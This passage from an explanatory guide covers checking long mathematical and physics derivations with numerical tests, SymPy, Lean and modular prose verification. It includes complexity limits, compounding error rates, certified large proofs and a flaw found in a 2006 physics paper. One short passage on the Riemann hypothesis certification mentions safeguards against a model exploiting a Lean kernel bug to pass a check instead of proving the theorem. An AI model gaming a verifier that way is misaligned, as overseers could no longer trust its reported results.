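                + P(the combining program is wrong)
```

where P stands for probability. The three faults don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

Testing all the views removes the first term. The shirt problem illustrates the remaining terms. Its one calculation is 14.40 ÷ 0.4. Entering 0.6 instead of 0.4 is a transcription error, and the calculator correctly divides by 0.6 to get 24. If the question had asked how much the customer saved, the answer would be $21.60, and reporting the quotient, $36, would be a fault in the combining program. Misusing L'Hôpital's rule is the same kind of fault, since both derivatives are correct and the error lies in reporting the limit of their quotient as the original limit.

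Mohsenvand's results show how much these other terms can matter. He tested the model that hands its calculations to the exact calculator, and the model it was trained from, on 1,069 grade-school word problems he had not used during development. The original model solved 54.9%, and the one with the calculator solved 49.1%. The model with the calculator did worse whether or not it used the calculator on a problem, so he attributes the loss to its multi-step reasoning rather than to the arithmetic.

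## Checking long and research-level derivations

The solutions in the TPBench experiment averaged about eight steps. A research derivation can have hundreds of steps, with expressions too large to multiply out and objects that neither SymPy nor Mathlib defines.

### When a single step is too large

This identity has 40 variables:

```
(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)⋯(a₂₀ − b₂₀) = (b₁ − a₁)(b₂ − a₂)⋯(b₂₀ − a₂₀)
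```

The identity holds because each bracket on the right is the negative of the matching one on the left, and the 20 minus signs cancel. But `expand` multiplies out both sides first, which produces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 terms on each. This is called intermediate expression swell, where the input and the answer are short but the expressions in between are very large.

Testing the identity at random numbers avoids the growth in terms that comes from expanding both sides. One test takes 40 subtractions and 38 multiplications, and with random integers from 1 to a million, a false identity of this degree has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing. Replacing each aᵢ − bᵢ with a single variable dᵢ also helps, because each side becomes a single product and the identity is then obvious.

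Coefficients can swell too. To simplify a fraction, `cancel` has to find the common factor of the numerator and denominator. The classical method is Euclid's algorithm, which divides one polynomial by the other and repeats the process with the remainder. A textbook example starts from

```
x⁸ + x⁶ − 3x⁴ − 3x³ + 8x² + 2x − 5
3x⁶ + 5x⁴ − 4x² − 9x + 21
```

These have no common factor, but the last remainder is −1288744821/543589225. Modern systems avoid much of this growth by calculating modulo primes.

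#### Doubly exponential worst cases

Gröbner bases supply the certificates for `linear_combination`, but their worst case is doubly exponential in the number of variables n. For example, the doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 for n = 3, about 4 billion for n = 5, and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

Many practical problems are easier. *Need Polynomial Systems be Doubly-exponential?* (2016) points out that the cost is only singly exponential in n when the equations have finitely many solutions, as x − y = 4 and xy = 1 do. It is doubly exponential in the dimension of the solution set, which is roughly the number of free parameters. A physics derivation with a dozen unspecified constants is therefore much harder than a school problem with the same number of symbols.

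Quantifier elimination can check inequalities over the real numbers. It rewrites a claim as an equivalent one without "for all" or "there exists". For example, "there exists a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² ≥ 4c. In principle, this method decides every claim about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities, including those on which `nlinarith` fails.

The best-known general algorithm is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD). It divides the space of possible values into cells on which each polynomial keeps the same sign, then tests one point per cell. For the earlier step x³ + 1 ≥ x² + x, the difference between the sides is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is zero at −1 and 1. These points separate three intervals, and testing x = −2, 0 and 2, one from each interval, gives −9, 1 and 3. The inequality therefore holds exactly when x ≥ −1.

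CAD eliminates variables one at a time, and each elimination roughly squares the degrees, so degree 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256. *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2024) describes the result as a wall that decades of improvements have pushed back but not removed. A 1988 paper by Davenport and Heintz, listed in *Lecture notes on complexity of quantifier elimination over the reals* (2021), showed that real quantifier elimination is doubly exponential in the worst case, whatever the algorithm.

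If a step is too large, its check doesn't finish. A SymPy call keeps running until something stops it, so a checker should run each call in a separate process and be able to stop that process. Lean has a limit measured in "heartbeats", which count memory allocations rather than seconds, so a slower computer reaches the limit at the same point in the proof. A time limit, such as the 60 seconds in HERMES, can produce different results on different machines.

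### Small error rates over many steps

In the audit of HERMES, people judged 86% of the sampled MATH500 translations faithful. If each translation in a 20-step derivation independently had an 86% chance of being faithful, the chance that all 20 were faithful would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Raising that to 90% would require each translation to have about a 99.5% chance of being faithful.

Real translation errors are correlated. A translator that wrongly declares x a natural number in the first step of a 20-step derivation will probably do so in the other 19, and one that handles a subject well will tend to get every step right. Suppose that accuracy per step is 98% on four-fifths of derivations and 38% on the rest. The average is still 86%, but now about 53% of derivations have no translation error. Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor predictor of the share of derivations without translation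 errors, and a study should report both.

False acceptances also accumulate. Suppose 5% of written steps are wrong and the checker confirms every correct step and one wrong step in ten. About 0.5% of the confirmed steps are then wrong. If the steps are independent, about 10% of 20-step derivations in which every step is confirmed contain a wrong step, as do about 65% of 200-step ones. Correlated errors would change these figures. A writer who misremembers a formula may use it throughout, and a checker that misses the mistake once will probably miss it again.

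*LeanSide* (2026), a study of a Lean-based system for checking students' proofs, included 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct. The system marked 11 of them as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%. If each proof had ten steps and failures were independent, a failure rate of only about 3% per step would produce this result.

An error does more damage when more results depend on it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 preprints on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one preprint and a construction that the other two relied on.

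If Lean's kernel accepts a complete proof of the final theorem, a mistranslated intermediate lemma can't make that theorem false. At worst, the proof takes a different route from the written one. Only the final statement and its definitions have to be translated correctly. However, the Lean proof doesn't show that the written derivation is sound, because it may avoid the derivation's mistakes.

### Which subjects the software covers

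SymPy can test a step only if it has rules for the functions involved, although the person checking can sometimes supply them. For example, the Airy function Ai satisfies Ai″ = x·Ai. Given this equation, which must come from a reliable source, SymPy can differentiate it to confirm that Ai‴ = Ai + x·Ai′, even if it treats Ai as an unknown function.

General tensor manipulations were among the operations that the TPBench checker could not verify. One way around this is to fix the dimension and write out the components. In three dimensions, the identity

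```
Σᵢ εᵢⱼₖ εᵢₘₙ = δⱼₘ δₖₙ − δⱼₙ δₖₘ
```

becomes 81 equations between whole numbers, one for each choice of j, k, m and n. But a test in one dimension says nothing about others. The equation Rᵢⱼ = ½R·gᵢⱼ, which relates two measures of curvature, holds on every two-dimensional surface and fails for most curved spaces of higher dimension.

Asymptotic claims cause a different problem because they concern only sufficiently large values. For example, x^(1/100) is eventually larger than ln x, but at x = 10¹⁰⁰ the power is only 10 while the logarithm is about 230. The power doesn't overtake the logarithm until x is about 10²⁸¹, so a numerical test at ordinary values would reject a correct step. In Lean, the statement has to include "eventually", for which Mathlib has a standard notation.

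#### Physics in Lean

When a library lacks the right objects, a model may substitute simpler ones. *FormalScience* (2026), which tested a system for translating physics into Lean, calls this notational collapse. In one example, the Lean version replaced a quantum state vector with a single complex number. In another, an electromagnetism problem became a statement about real numbers, without any of the vector calculus.

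Such a change can hide errors. In quantum mechanics, the position x and momentum p are operators, and xp − px equals iħ. If the translator declares both as complex numbers, `ring` proves that xp = px, and a derivation that wrongly swaps them passes. SymPy also treats xp and px as equal unless the user declares the symbols with `commutative=False`.

*AxQM* (2026), a benchmark for textbook quantum mechanics in Lean, describes a more basic obstacle. Physics texts often don't distinguish a physical object from the mathematical object that represents it. Choosing that representation is a modelling step, which no proof assistant can check, even in principle.

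#### Building the missing definitions

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics. Language models can now write much of what it lacks. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Claude had to develop several advanced theories to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

However, someone has to check a missing definition when it appears in the theorem itself. Kevin Buzzard gives two examples in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depended on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself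 by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement unprovable.

### How people check research-level proofs

The largest recent proofs contain far more text than anyone could read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. The table summarises their account in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

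| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

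The checkers worked on an exported file containing only the raw proof, so malicious code in the Lean sources couldn't interfere. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Anyone can now repeat this kind of check with the command `lake check --paranoid`, which runs Lean's own kernel and four others on a project (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). On eight processor threads, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

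These precautions guard against a model that exploits a kernel bug instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen a model try this without being explicitly asked.

A certified proof can still be hard to understand. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the argument lacked a complete human explanation.

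#### Time, computing and human work

Formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took Claude 11 days of largely autonomous work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the formal proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The theorem's statement fits on one line but can still be written incorrectly. Buzzard shows a version that is false because it allows a, b and c to be 0.

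Mathematicians also formalize ordinary papers. In early 2026, Mitchell Taylor and a collaborator put two of their joint papers into Lean within a month. Taylor had little programming experience and estimates that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that the formal versions were right. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically divides into five or six nearly independent parts. Taylor uses formal proofs of such parts as "checkpoints", which suits long derivations because he can find a mistake before anything else depends on it.

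Lean code that accompanies a paper may prove less than the paper claims. In the OpenAI release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it does. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

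### An error in a 2006 physics paper

Formalization can expose mistakes that have survived for years. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add some standard results to Physlib, a Lean library for physics. He chose a widely cited 2006 paper because its mathematical style made an error seem unlikely. The paper asks when a certain energy function V is bounded below, which means that it never drops below some fixed number. It can be written as

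```
V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)
```

where K is a positive number and k is a vector of length at most 1. The functions J₂ and J₄ depend on the parameters of the model. The paper claimed that V is bounded below exactly when every k satisfies J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

This looks right, because for each fixed k it is the correct condition for a quadratic in K. But different values of k may have different lower bounds, and V needs one bound that works for all of them. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². The condition holds, since J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and k₂ must then be 0. Now take k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) for a small positive angle θ. Completing the square gives the lowest value of V over all K:

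```
−sin²θ / (4(1 − cos θ)²) = −¼ cot²(θ/2)
```

This is about −25 at θ = 0.2 and −2,500 at θ = 0.02, so V has no lower bound. Tooby-Smith verified a similar family of points in Lean.

Testing the formulas with SymPy would not have revealed the error, because the formulas are correct. The mistake is in the words "exactly when". If V is bounded below, the condition holds, but the converse is false. Proving the equivalence in Lean required proving both directions. In principle, quantifier elimination could also have refuted the equivalence, but the general model has 14 real parameters in addition to K, the bound and the three components of k.

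Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization. He expects little effect on later work, because the error concerns only cases on the border between stable and unstable. He wrote the formalization without extensive use of AI.

When a Lean proof of a published result fails, the error may be in the source. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that builds Lean theories from the literature on finite simple groups, separately records errors in published statements, errors in published proofs, and mistranslations into Lean.

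### Keeping the prose but stating the premises

For subjects that Lean libraries don't yet cover, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose a compromise. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules in ordinary prose, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. An algebra step might look like this:

```
premises:    x is a length, so x > 0;  x(x − 1) = 0
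conclusion:  x = 1
proof:       x is not zero, so divide both sides by x
```

A model then checks each module separately. Its input is the module plus the premises and conclusions of any other modules it relies on, and the model must confirm that those premises hold. A final model call combines the reports into a verdict.

One of their examples is a competition proof that shows a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly takes this to mean that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two passages are far apart in the full proof, but the module places the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it.

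Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 proofs of research problems from the First Proof project, in which referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the modules and 54% when it read the original proofs, a difference of about three errors. Almost the same share of its objections were correct, 77% with the modules and 76% with the original proofs. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. It also flagged several other passages per paper, some of which may contain errors that nobody has reported.

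In a separate test on competition proofs, checking the rewritten proof in a single call also worked better than checking the original, so part of the gain comes from the rewriting itself.

The format doesn't guarantee correctness as Lean does, because a model still checks each module and may correct a mistake while rewriting. But it works for subjects without a formal library, and it makes explicit the premises that SymPy and Lean need as input. A checker could therefore send each module that concludes with an equation to SymPy and use the model only for the others.

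### A working order

For a long derivation, it makes sense to start with cheap checks and save the expensive ones for the steps that need them:

1. **Substitute numbers.** The automatic checks by Elimelech and colleagues took about 25 milliseconds each, and anyone can repeat a calculation that refutes a step. Asymptotic claims and approximations need a different test.
2. **Run SymPy on the steps that survive.** It can prove an identity for all allowed values, and the translation is simpler than for Lean.
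3. **Use Lean for undecided steps and for those that carry the result.** Safe averaged about seven proof attempts per step, so a long derivation may not justify checking every line this way. Priority should go to lines on which many others depend, and to inequalities, equivalences and steps with side conditions. If the final result matters more than the written route to it, and the definitions exist, a Lean proof of the final theorem is worth more than many separate checks.
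4. **Give the rest to a person or a critic model.** This includes the premises, the choice of model or theorem, and the comparison of each Lean statement with the text. A person should read the premises that support the most steps.

The report on the derivation should then list every line, including those that nobody checked. Here is one for the earlier calculation of how high a ball rises:

| Line | Checked by | Assumptions | Verdict |
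|---|---|---|---|
| 1. v₀ − gt = 0 | A person | Constant g, no air resistance | Accepted as a premise |
| 2. t = v₀/g | SymPy | Line 1, g ≠ 0 | Confirmed |
| 3. h = v₀t | A person | Constant speed | Rejected, because the ball slows down |
| 4. h = v₀²/g | SymPy | Lines 2 and 3 | Confirmed, but depends on line 3 |

The record should give the values used in each numerical test, and the software version and declared assumptions for each SymPy check. For Lean, it should give the formal statement, the Lean and Mathlib versions, the axioms, and the name of whoever compared the statement with the text. Any overall percentage should come with its denominator. In this example, SymPy confirmed both steps it was given, but those are only half of the lines.
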